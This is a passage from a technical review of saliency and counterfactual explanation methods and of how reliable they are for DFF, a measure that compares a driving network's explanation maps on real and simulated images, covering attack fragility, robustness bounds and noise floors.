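which is no better than a coin flip. It holds under two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions with either behaviour. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet the second condition.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input but not near it, which can give the feature any score. In the min example, the term min(x₁, 1) gets an Integrated Gradients score of 1 at x₁ = 2 from a zero baseline, and the term x₁/2 would get the same score. A small change in x₁ would change only x₁/2, so the user cannot tell from the score which term the model contains.

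The theorem does not cover every explainer. Gradients do not satisfy completeness or depend on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can be used to answer the same kind of question if the range is small enough. Mask searches and counterfactual explainers do not generally satisfy completeness either. The theorem also describes the worst case over a class of models, so it does not give an error rate for any particular steering network.

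To test whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the maps to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel. A DFF grid cell covers about 50 to 1,000 pixels, and explainers may do better at that scale, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

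A later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), examines how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows from the prediction. Common explanations add nothing if the user makes only weak assumptions about the model, or none. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. For DFF, this is a reason to measure the steering network's local behaviour before interpreting its maps.

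*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but a different subject. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every feature) at once. The proof relies on equally good models ranking the features differently, so it matters more when developers retrain a model than when they test a frozen one.

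### Counterfactual maps against gradient maps

The main argument for counterfactual explainers is that they test an intervention. The map comes from an altered image that the model processed, so the tester can check how far the output moved, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of a tiny change. In the planted-patch experiment, the counterfactual maps also located evidence that the researchers knew the model was using. Bilodeau and colleagues include Fong and Vedaldi's mask search among methods that have outperformed SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks, but add that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

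The argument against counterfactual explainers is that many different interventions can move the output, and the settings determine which one the search returns. Suppose an explainer looks for the smallest total change to the inputs of F that lowers the output by 0.1. At (2, 1) it lowers x₂ by 0.2, giving the map (0, 0.2). At (0.9, 1) it lowers x₁ by 0.1, giving (0.1, 0). The distance between the two maps is 0.025, which lies between the distances for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The second map assigns zero to x₂ because a smaller change to x₁ was enough, even though the output depends on x₂ just as much as before.

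Other settings give other maps for the same model at the same input, (0.9, 1):

| Intended change in output | Size penalty | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Down 0.1 | Sum of absolute changes | (0.1, 0) |
| Down 0.1 | Sum of squared changes | (0.08, 0.04) |
| Down 0.3 | Sum of absolute changes | (0.3, 0) |
| Up 0.3 | Sum of absolute changes | (0.1, 0.4) |

The result also depends on the search procedure. Lowering the output by 1.2 from (2, 1) requires changing x₂ by 2.4 or x₁ by only 2.2. A search that follows the gradient, as the DFF search does, would still change only x₂, because the gradient for x₁ is zero at the starting point. Safaei and colleagues acknowledge most of these dependencies.

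They also checked how much the choice of explainer affected their results. They paired each of 60 real frames from the forest and highway scenes with the output of ten image generators, which gave 600 pairs per model. For each pair, they computed one distance from counterfactual maps and another from plain gradient maps. The table shows how closely the two distances agreed in rank and how each related to output agreement.

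| Model | Rank correlation of the two distances (95% interval) | Output agreement against counterfactual distance | Output agreement against gradient distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | 0.874 (0.844 to 0.897) | −0.051 | −0.117 |
| Steering | 0.128 (0.044 to 0.210) | −0.072 | −0.054 |
| Lane lines | 0.109 (0.028 to 0.188) | −0.019 | −0.294 |

The two explainers largely agree on which pairs are far apart for drivable area, but barely agree for steering and lane lines. A tester who sent the 10% of pairs with the largest distances for manual review would pick mostly different pairs with each explainer. The intervals are probably too narrow because ten pairs share each real frame, but wider intervals would not raise the low agreement values.

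Even the high value for drivable area does not show that the explainers found the same evidence. The check compares distances rather than the maps themselves, and DFF for this model mainly reflects changes in the overall size of the scores. Both explainers may be picking up a change in how strongly the model responds to the synthetic image, without agreeing on which parts of the image it uses. Repeating the check with every map rescaled to the same total would help to separate agreement about location from agreement about response strength.

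The low agreement values don't show which explainer is at fault. Gradient maps are noisy at the pixel level, so they may be weaker than the counterfactual maps. Random variation in the counterfactual search seems unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because lane-line maps were the most repeatable when Safaei and colleagues restarted the search, yet had the lowest agreement between explainers. The planted-patch experiment supports the counterfactual maps for steering, but it doesn't settle the matter because the researchers could not build a working version for the drivable-area and lane-line models.

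Safaei and colleagues also used gradients to design shortcuts and planted them in synthetic images, but DFF did not respond significantly. They attribute this to the gradient method, which has a different objective from the counterfactual search. That is plausible given the low agreement for two of the models, but the result would have been the same if DFF had missed real shortcuts.

The paper concludes that one finding holds with either explainer, namely that output agreement is a poor predictor of DFF. The correlations in the table are mostly close to zero with both methods, although the lane-line value of −0.294 is a partial exception. These correlations are weaker support than they appear, because a distance consisting entirely of noise would also be unrelated to output agreement. The evidence better supports the paper's more cautious conclusion that DFF is a way to screen a population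 of images, not a precise score for each generator.

### Fixing the question first

Since explainers measure different quantities, the tester has to decide which quantity matters before looking at any maps. Krishna and colleagues' participants often preferred the map that matched their intuition. A tester who did the same would tend to choose whichever explainer highlighted the road, and would be less likely to notice when a model relies on the sky.

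| Question about each image | Suitable explainer | Settings to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Where would a tiny change affect the output? | Gradient | Which output to explain |
| How much did each region add, compared with a reference? | Integrated Gradients | Reference and path |
| Would hiding a region change the output? | Occlusion or a deletion mask | Replacement content and region size |
| What small change would shift the output by a set amount? | Counterfactual search | Target, penalties and number of steps |

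In the motivating case for DFF, the tester wants to know whether the turn would disappear if the pedestrian were hidden in the real image or the road sign were hidden in the synthetic one. The tester may not need an explainer to answer this. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Here the tester could remove each object from each image, one at a time, using the same kind of replacement throughout, and record the change in steering angle.

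Direct queries require many model evaluations when the tester doesn't know what to remove. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output can change no faster than its input, and a user who wants to detect a 1% change in output when features move by 5%. Their formula gives a detection rate of 92% after five evaluations for one feature, but for ten features that may act together, a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A camera image has far more than ten pixels, so the tester either limits the search to a short list of objects or uses an explainer to suggest candidates and then tests those directly.

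Comparing explainers becomes informative once the question is fixed. If two deletion methods with equally plausible replacements rank the pairs differently, the result depends on a detail that the tester did not mean to measure. Gradients and Integrated Gradients may disagree only because they are defined differently, and averaging their maps would mix two quantities. Agreement is weaker evidence when two methods use the same replacement or image segments, because they can then share the same error. For DFF, comparing the 2026 pixel search with the original mask search would be a closer check than using plain gradients, with both searches set to move the output by 0.1 in the same direction.

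## How a model's local robustness affects its explanation maps

Two images that look identical can have very different maps, even when the tester uses the same question and explainer for both. The stability of a gradient map depends on how fast the model's gradient changes from one input to the next, whereas local robustness concerns how fast the output changes. A model can therefore have a very steady output and still have unstable gradient maps. For explainers that remove parts of the image, a steady output does limit how much the maps can change. The counterfactual searches that DFF uses may return faint noise on a model that is not robust.

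### Curvature and kinks

If the model F is smooth, a small change δ to the input moves the gradient map by approximately

∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x) ≈ H(x)δ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for pixels i and j is the rate at which the score of pixel i changes as pixel j changes. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map is the same for every image. The more sharply the model curves in the direction of δ, the more the map moves. The output changes by about ∇F(x)·δ, which is zero if δ is at right angles to the gradient. Such a change can leave the output almost where it was and still rearrange the map.

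Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, apply this to a very simple nonlinear model, F(x) = g(w·x), which passes one weighted sum of the pixels through a curve g. The gradient map is g′(w·x)w, and δ changes every score in it by the relative amount

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst δ moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the d weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, this comes to ε√d, whereas a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically gives about ε. The steering network takes 200 by 66 pixels in three colours, so d is 39,600. In a linear model with equal weights and this many inputs, the worst pattern would have about 200 times the effect of a random one. Someone who searches for the worst pattern can therefore move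 a map much further than sensor noise of the same strength would.

In this model every map is a multiple of w, so changing the input can make the map stronger or weaker but cannot shift evidence from one place to another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives an upper bound on map movement for the same kind of model, so the bound covers only changes in strength. Evidence can change place only if the model combines several such units.

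Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and the gradient is constant inside each one. The Hessian there is zero, so the formula predicts no movement. The gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions, where it jumps.

The function F = max(x₁, x₂) is a small ReLU network, since it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the left and right lane lines, and the model relies on the stronger one. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient map is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the map is (0, 1). The mean squared distance between the maps is 1, the largest this model can produce. The same flip occurs even between the closer inputs (1.0000, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.0000). The model is nevertheless locally robust everywhere, because its output never changes by more than its input does.

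### The same two inputs under other explainers

The kink affects other explainers in different ways. In the table, SHAP and the removal method set an absent line's strength to zero, Integrated Gradients uses (0, 0) as its baseline, and the counterfactual explainer searches for the smallest total change. The last column gives the distance after rescaling each map to a total of 1.

| Explainer | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance | Distance, rescaled |
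|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Removing one line at a time | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, output up 0.1 | (0.10, 0) | (0, 0.10) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, output down 0.1 | (0.10, 0.09) | (0.09, 0.10) | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

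Integrated Gradients was steady near the kink in the earlier one-feature example because its path crossed the kink, which averaged the two slopes. Here the straight path from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99) runs alongside the kink without crossing it. The left line has the larger value along the whole path, so it gets the whole score.

SHAP gives the left line a score of 0.505, the average of the 1.00 it adds when it comes first and the 0.01 it adds when it comes second. Removing one line at a time gives tiny scores because the remaining line can substitute for the missing one. The distance between the maps from this removal method is small only because their scores are small, and after rescaling, the map flips completely.

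The counterfactual map depends on whether the target is above or below the current output. The search can raise the output by strengthening only the line that is already stronger, but it has to weaken both lines to lower it. The 2026 version of DFF sets the target's direction from the current output, so the same pair of images could have steady or unstable maps depending on which side the output is on.

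### The attacks on explanation maps

Ghorbani and colleagues were among the first to show how much explanation maps can change on full-size networks. They used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and SqueezeNet, a small pretrained classifier. For each photograph, they searched for the change that most altered the map while leaving the predicted label the same and keeping the change to each pixel within a limit. They tested maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the output score back through the layers relative to a reference input. The search ran for 300 steps and had three versions. One lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and the third shifted importance towards a chosen region.

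In one example, the network labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the change, but the highlighting in all three maps moved from the truck to a cloud above it. A tester who saw those maps would conclude that the model now relied on the sky instead of the truck.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random changes as a control, and these matter more for simulation testing because a renderer does not search for the worst change. They moved each pixel up or down at random by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For all three explainers, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Changes found by searching for the worst case altered the maps far more, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. But they also report that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly disturbed small pockets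 of pixels. DFF's pooling would probably hide much of that disturbance, although none of these experiments tested pooled maps.

Keeping the label fixed is a loose constraint, since a classifier's scores can move a good deal before its label changes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a tighter one. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

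‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

where h is the explanation map, hₜ is a target map taken from an unrelated image, and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. They ran this on 100 images for each of six explainers, using a classifier called VGG-16. The maps came to resemble their targets closely, so that a photograph of a dog, for instance, had the map of a cat. The label never changed, and the median change in the class probabilities was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

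Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. For networks that replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d is the distance between the two inputs measured along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. As the parameter β grows, the rounded corner tightens, softplus approaches ReLU, and the upper limit goes to infinity, so the theorem places no restriction on a true ReLU network.

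The max function shows the effect of β. Its softplus version is (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)). With β = 100, the maps at the two inputs are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). Scaled to length 1, they are 0.84 apart, which is below the bound of about 1.0. With β = 1,000, the map flips almost completely between the two inputs. With β = 1, the two maps are nearly identical, but the output is 1.69 instead of 1.00, so they describe a noticeably different function from the one under test.

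The theorem covers only the gradient, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar for methods that pass scores back through the layers. Other maps are made from a transformer's attention weights, which record how much each part of the input draws on the others. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove that the sensitivity of these maps depends on how concentrated the attention can become. Low curvature alone does not make them steady, which is a concern for anyone testing a transformer-based driving model.

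### What a steady output guarantees

SHAP was steady in the max example, and there is a general reason for this. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, relate the steadiness of some explainers to that of the model's output. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Few networks satisfy this everywhere with a useful L, so the paper requires it only for most nearby pairs:

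P[ |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − α

where x and x′ come from the data and r sets what counts as nearby. The paper calls an explainer "astute" to the extent that its maps obey the same kind of rule, with a constant λ in place of L.

Explainers that remove one feature at a time score feature i as the output for the whole image minus the output without that feature. Between two nearby images x and x′, each of those outputs can change by at most L‖x − x′‖, so the score can change by at most twice that. Combining d features in Euclidean distance multiplies the limit by √d, which gives λ = 2√d L. SHAP has the same constant because its scores are averages of such differences. RISE scores a feature by the average output over random masks that keep it. Its constant is λ = √d L, but the proof requires the model to be Lipschitz for every nearby pair.

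In the max example, L is 1 and d is 2, so λ is about 2.8. The two inputs are 0.014 apart, so the SHAP maps can differ by at most 0.04, and they differ by 0.014. The gradient maps differ by 1.41, a hundred times the distance between the inputs, which is possible because the theorems do not cover gradients.

The guarantee is weak for a camera image. The constant is about 400L when all 39,600 input values are separate features, and 32L, which is still loose, when the features are the 256 grid cells. The theorems also limit only how far the scores move in absolute terms, so the rescaled removal map can flip completely without violating them. The argument compares the model's output on pairs of images with parts missing, so the model has to be smooth on those as well as on ordinary frames. Khan and colleagues state this as an extra assumption for SHAP.

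They tested the theory on simulated data, two small tabular datasets and two sets of small images. Training the same network with a tighter limit on L made the maps of all three explainers steadier, as predicted. The measured steadiness was always above the guaranteed minimum, often by a wide margin. RISE has the smallest constant in theory but was consistently the least steady in practice, so the bounds are a poor guide for choosing between explainers. The bounds imply that a smooth model has steady maps for these methods, but a rough model may also have steady maps.

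### Counterfactual searches and faint noise

Safaei and colleagues chose a counterfactual explainer partly because they think counterfactuals avoid ordinary saliency maps' lack of robustness. Research on image classifiers gives reasons to doubt this when the model is not locally robust.

A counterfactual search closely resembles an adversarial attack, which tries to fool a classifier with a change that people cannot see. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name". It also notes that most attack methods make small changes to many variables, although people would find a change to a few variables easier to understand. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) gives the example of a picture of a bird, where the smallest edit in practice spreads across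 the image instead of being concentrated on the bird.

The most direct evidence is in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), which searched for image changes within a fixed budget that would raise a classifier's confidence in a target class. On an ordinary classifier, the search quickly reached very high confidence, but the changes were high-frequency noise. On classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, the changes produced features of the target class. Later methods start from this problem. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) calls using attacks directly impractical for models that are not robust. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use an image generator to keep the edits realistic, but still need a second, robust classifier to steer the search away from trivial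 changes.

None of these experiments used a steering network or DFF's search, so applying their results to DFF is an inference. A linear example shows why the inference is plausible. Suppose a steering model has 39,600 weights, each either 0.0001 or -0.0001. Changing every input value by 0.025, about six brightness levels out of 255, moves the output by 0.1. Changing only a tenth of the values, all in one region, has the same effect if each changes by 0.25. Both edits have the same average absolute change, so the size penalty in the 2026 search does not favour the compact edit.

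The optimiser favours the scattered edit. If the roughness penalty has little influence, Adam's first step changes each value by about 0.03, which moves this linear model's output by about 0.12, past the target. The map at that point is close to 0.03 everywhere and contains no information about location. Later steps may shrink the edit, but the size penalty doesn't make them concentrate it.

The roughness penalty, which Safaei and colleagues describe as keeping the change smooth, does discourage fine noise, but its weight is small. The original mask search was probably better protected against such noise because it could not adjust pixel values freely. The planted-patch experiment also shows that the 2026 maps are not always flat, though that network had been fine-tuned to depend on one small area. Inspecting the altered images for the unmodified steering network would be the best way to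 settle the question.

Noise-like edits may still be meaningful. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) found that the features robust models learn to ignore overlap significantly with features that carry meaning for people. A faint edit to the texture of the road might therefore reflect something real about how the model recognises roads, but a tester would still find it difficult to tell such an edit apart from a pattern that happens to exploit the network.

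Counterfactuals can also be unstable even when the model's behaviour is ordinary. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proves that even for a linear classifier, the closest counterfactual is unstable under random noise, and that the amount of instability depends only on the number of dimensions. If the boundary is w·x = 0 and w has length 1, the closest counterfactual to x is x − (w·x)w. Adding noise δ to x moves the counterfactual by δ − (w·δ)w, which is nearly all of δ. With independent noise of variance 1 on each of d features, the expected squared movement is d − 1.

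This result has limited relevance to DFF because a decisive map records the edit, not the edited image. The edit is −(w·x)w, and noise δ moves it by only (w·δ)w, whose expected squared size is 1 in any number of dimensions. The 2026 search also aims for a fixed shift from the current output instead of a fixed boundary, so for a linear model the smallest edit would be the same for every image, except at pixels that reach the limits of the brightness scale. The remaining instability comes from the model's nonlinearity and the search.

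The table of blind spots in the original DFF paper lists a model's lack of robustness as a problem only for pixel comparison, but it is a problem for DFF too. If very small changes to an image can move the output by the required amount, the search has many nearly equal edits to choose from, and a slight difference between two images can determine which edit it returns.

### Whether the model or the explainer is at fault

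Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability of gradient maps to the network. A gradient map is meant to show the model's sensitivity at one input, and in their experiments it did so correctly both before and after the input was changed. If the two maps differ, it is because the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) similarly attributes the grainy look of gradient maps for ReLU networks to the network's real reliance on fine detail. Methods that smooth away the grain explain a substitute for the model rather than the model itself.

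In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations. For other models, they prove that smoothing the model before explaining it gives more stable maps. They argue that this added robustness can make an explanation less faithful, and they prove that the trade-off exists for SmoothGrad.

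The max function shows that "robustness of the model" must mean more than a steady output if the claim is to cover gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained to resist adversarial attacks, using 1,000 test images per dataset. The resistant networks had steadier gradient maps under random noise. But they did worse on all three datasets on a score that divides map movement by the change in the network's raw outputs, where lower is better. On a set of clothing images, for example, they scored 13.12, against 11.03 for the ordinary networks. Part of this gap may arise because resistant training makes the outputs move less, which would raise the ratio even if the maps moved no more than before.

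In other cases, the explainer is clearly the cause of the instability. Khan and colleagues describe a version of LIME for tabular data that sorts each feature into bins before explaining it. Two inputs on either side of a bin edge can have completely different maps, however smooth the model is, while two quite different inputs in the same bins have identical maps. Sarpong and Commey likewise attribute adversarial manipulation to the assumptions built into each explanation method.

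*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why even a correctly computed gradient can be a poor explanation. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and the paper proves that the part of a model's gradient at right angles to this surface can take any value without affecting the model's output on the data. For example, if x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, the models x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ agree on every real input, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10). Much of a gradient map may therefore describe how the model would respond to images that never occur.

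Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the two sources of instability. They object that robustness tests usually treat two inputs as similar if they look similar, when the model may treat them very differently. On one image, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the output has changed that much, a different map is no evidence against the explainer. They therefore count an input x̃ as similar to x only if it meets both conditions:

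|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the raw score of the predicted class. They generate such inputs with a small generative network, which they train separately for each image, and measure the average distance between the maps.

To check that the measure reflects the explainer rather than the model, they trained an accurate and an inaccurate classifier on each of three datasets. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both classifiers, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On one dataset, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate classifier and fourth for the inaccurate one.

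Controlling for the output is a clear improvement, and a tester can apply it to steering angles by discarding altered images that change the angle. However, it does not settle whether the model or the explanation method caused the maps to differ. The two inputs in the max example have the same output, so they count as similar, and the gradient would score badly for correctly showing that the model had switched lane lines. A test that expects maps to match whenever outputs are equal assumes that the case DFF is meant to detect does not occur. The limit δ was also generous in the examples that Kiourti and colleagues show, at 5 units of raw score.

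They also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer but the least faithful, which fits Tan and Tian's trade-off. Its low faithfulness score may be partly due to the test, which replaced features with a black or average image. SmoothGrad had also scored lower than Integrated Gradients on a similar test in Han and colleagues' experiments.

In a paired comparison, the tester's question determines whether a flipped map counts as an error. In the lane-line example, the gradient's flip should count as a change in evidence for a tester who wants to know which line the steering would follow if the paint faded slightly, but not for one who wants to know whether the model uses both lines.

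### From tiny changes to real–synthetic pairs

Most of these results concern changes too small to see. A photograph and its simulated copy often differ by far more than 8 brightness levels, and the approximation H(x)δ does not hold over such distances. For a smooth model, the exact difference between the gradient maps of a real image xᵣ and a synthetic image xₛ is

∇F(xₛ) − ∇F(xᵣ) = ∫₀¹ H(xᵣ + t(xₛ − xᵣ)) (xₛ − xᵣ) dt

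which adds up the curvature along the whole line between them. A low curvature at the real image is therefore no guarantee that the maps will match. For a ReLU network, the line may cross a great many region boundaries, each with its own jump, and the jumps may add up or partly cancel.

The fragility experiments show that even tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its explanation map, but they do not predict how much the maps will differ for a real–synthetic pair. Attack results probably overstate the effect per unit of change, because rendering differences are not chosen to disturb the map. But rendering differences are much larger than the changes used in attacks, and they are not random either. For instance, a renderer may make every patch of asphalt too smooth, which shifts thousands of pixels consistently.

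Khan and colleagues' approach is easier to extend than the curvature bounds because it does not require the distance r to be small. Their estimates set r to the median distance between training points. A tester could choose r to cover typical real–synthetic distances and estimate L from the real–synthetic pairs. The resulting limit would apply to SHAP or removal maps but not to DFF's counterfactual maps, and it might be too loose to be useful at such distances.

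There is less direct evidence on larger, more natural changes. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-Driven Explanations Robust Against Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested models on data that differed from their training data and found that explanations could be unreliable even when the predictions were correct. Safaei and colleagues cite related work in which the distribution of a model's explanations shifts along with the distribution of its inputs. A simulated road scene is this kind of shift for a network trained on real driving. But DFF's developers would also expect a correct prediction with a surprising map if the model had reached the right answer from the wrong evidence, so these findings don't settle whether the map is unreliable or the model used the wrong evidence.

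## What unstable maps do to a measured distance

DFF squares the difference between two maps, so random errors in the maps raise the distance on average instead of cancelling out. Two maps that should be identical then have a distance above zero. Systematic errors can raise or lower the distance. For example, an explainer that largely ignores the model can give a distance near zero even when the model used quite different evidence on the two images.

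### The expected distance

For one cell of the grid, let R and S be the scores that the explainer gives on the real and the synthetic image, and let r and s be the scores that perfectly faithful maps would have. R and S vary with the random seed, the starting point of the search and other things unrelated to the model's evidence. The bias bᵣ is the average of R minus r, and bₛ is the average of S minus s. The mean square of any varying quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so

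E[(R − S)²] = (r − s + bᵣ − bₛ)² + Var(R) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(R, S)

The expected DFF is the average of this expression over the 256 cells. If the errors on the two images are independent, the covariance is zero. If the explainer is unbiased, or equally biased on both images, the bias terms drop out. If both conditions hold, the expression reduces to the true squared difference plus both variances. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derive the same result for distances between patterns of brain activity in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*.

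Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are independent and unbiased. Each variance is 0.01, so two maps with identical true scores have an expected measured distance of 0.02, the noise floor. A pair with a true distance of 0.01 measures 0.03 on average, and two thirds of that is noise. A pair with a true distance of 0.04 measures 0.06 on average, so a fourfold difference between the pairs looks twofold.

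The floor is easy to mistake for a real effect because it varies so little. The distance between identical maps averages over 256 cells, so if the errors are normal and independent from cell to cell, its standard deviation is only about 0.002. Nearly every pair would measure between 0.016 and 0.024, which a tester could take for a small but consistent simulation gap. In practice, errors in neighbouring cells are probably correlated, which would widen the range without lowering its centre.

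The standard deviation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and it suits the 2025 maps better than the 2026 ones. In the November paper, the baseline generator's mean steering distance was 2.38 × 10⁻⁴. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.011 per cell would produce that entire distance even if the evidence had not changed. For lane lines, a standard deviation of 0.0025 would be enough.

Shared errors lower the floor. If the errors on the two images had a correlation of 0.5, their covariance would be 0.005 and the floor would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Errors can be shared when the explainer uses the same seed for both images, or when the same road layout causes the same error in both maps.

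### Measuring the noise floor

A tester can estimate the floor by running the explainer twice on each image, with independent seeds. The two maps of the same image differ only by noise, so the distance between them shows how much noise there is. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, describe a corrected distance of this kind for brain recordings. With runs A and B, it is

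[d(Rᴬ, Sᴬ) + d(Rᴬ, Sᴮ) + d(Rᴮ, Sᴬ) + d(Rᴮ, Sᴮ)]/4 − [d(Rᴬ, Rᴮ) + d(Sᴬ, Sᴮ)]/2

where d is the mean squared difference between two maps. In the example above, the four distances between the real and synthetic maps average 0.03, the two distances between repeated maps average 0.02, and the result is 0.01, the true value.

The corrected distance can be negative, and if the true distance is zero it should be negative about half the time. It is also less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that their version of the correction has twice the variance of the ordinary distance between averaged maps when the true maps are identical and each image has two runs. A tester who wants to know whether a distance differs from zero should usually accept the lower precision.

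The correction removes only noise that changes between runs, so any bias stays in the measured distance no matter how often the tester repeats the search. A deterministic explainer produces the same map every time, which leaves nothing to subtract. The tester then has to vary something else, for example by adding faint noise to the image, and the floor will also include variation from the model's own sharp responses to small changes in the image.

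The restart check in the November paper gives a rough estimate of the floor for DFF. Safaei and colleagues report cosine similarities between maps from different restarts of 0.905 for steering, 0.960 for drivable area and 0.968 for lane lines. For two maps of equal overall size, the mean squared distance is 2(1 − cosine) times the mean squared score. The distance between restarts was therefore about 19% of the mean squared score for steering, 8% for drivable area and 6% for lane lines. If a simulated image moved the steering map by 25% on this measure, restart variation of this size would account for about three quarters of the distance. The standard search always starts from the unaltered image, so its floor may be different.

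In the planted-patch experiment, Safaei and colleagues also measured the distance between the original steering model's map and each copy's map of the same frame. It was 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the copy that relied on the patch and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the copy that relied on the road. The larger value is good evidence that DFF responds to a change of mechanism, but the smaller one is almost the same as the baseline generator's average on real–synthetic pairs. Fine-tuning may have altered how the second copy used the road, so the smaller value can't be attributed to noise alone. Still, it suggests that a steering DFF of ordinary size doesn't necessarily mean the model has switched from relying on the road to relying on something irrelevant.

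### When a low distance is misleading

An explainer that mostly traces the edges in an image makes the opposite error. Its maps can look convincing because lane lines, kerbs and cars all have strong edges. Its maps for two images will also match closely whenever the images have the same layout, as the KITTI pairs largely do.

In a simple model, each map is a mixture of the image's edges, with weight 1 − w, and the true evidence, with weight w. If both images have the same edges, the edges cancel, and the measured distance is w² times the true distance. With w = 0.2, a true distance of 0.01 becomes 0.0004. In the decomposition, the difference in bias cancels 80% of the true difference in every cell.

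The only way to find this error is to change the model and see whether the map changes. Repeated runs don't expose it because an edge map hardly varies between them, so the noise floor is close to zero and the explainer looks excellent. A percentile threshold doesn't help either, since it shrinks along with the distances.

When Safaei and colleagues replaced all the steering model's weights with random ones, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original maps. A model with random weights has learned nothing about roads, so some of the similarity must come from the image, the network's architecture or the search. The correlation can't be converted directly into a value of w, but it is high enough that a low steering DFF is weak reassurance.

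### Why noise weakens correlations

The original DFF paper compares DFF with output agreement on held-out pairs, finds only weak rank correlations (between −0.21 and 0.13), and concludes that DFF carries information that the older measures miss. Noise in DFF would also produce weak correlations, an effect called attenuation.

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. If DFF has a reliability of 0.25 over a set of image pairs, a quarter of the variance in its values reflects true differences between pairs and the rest is noise. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives the classical formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Rearranged, it is

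observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

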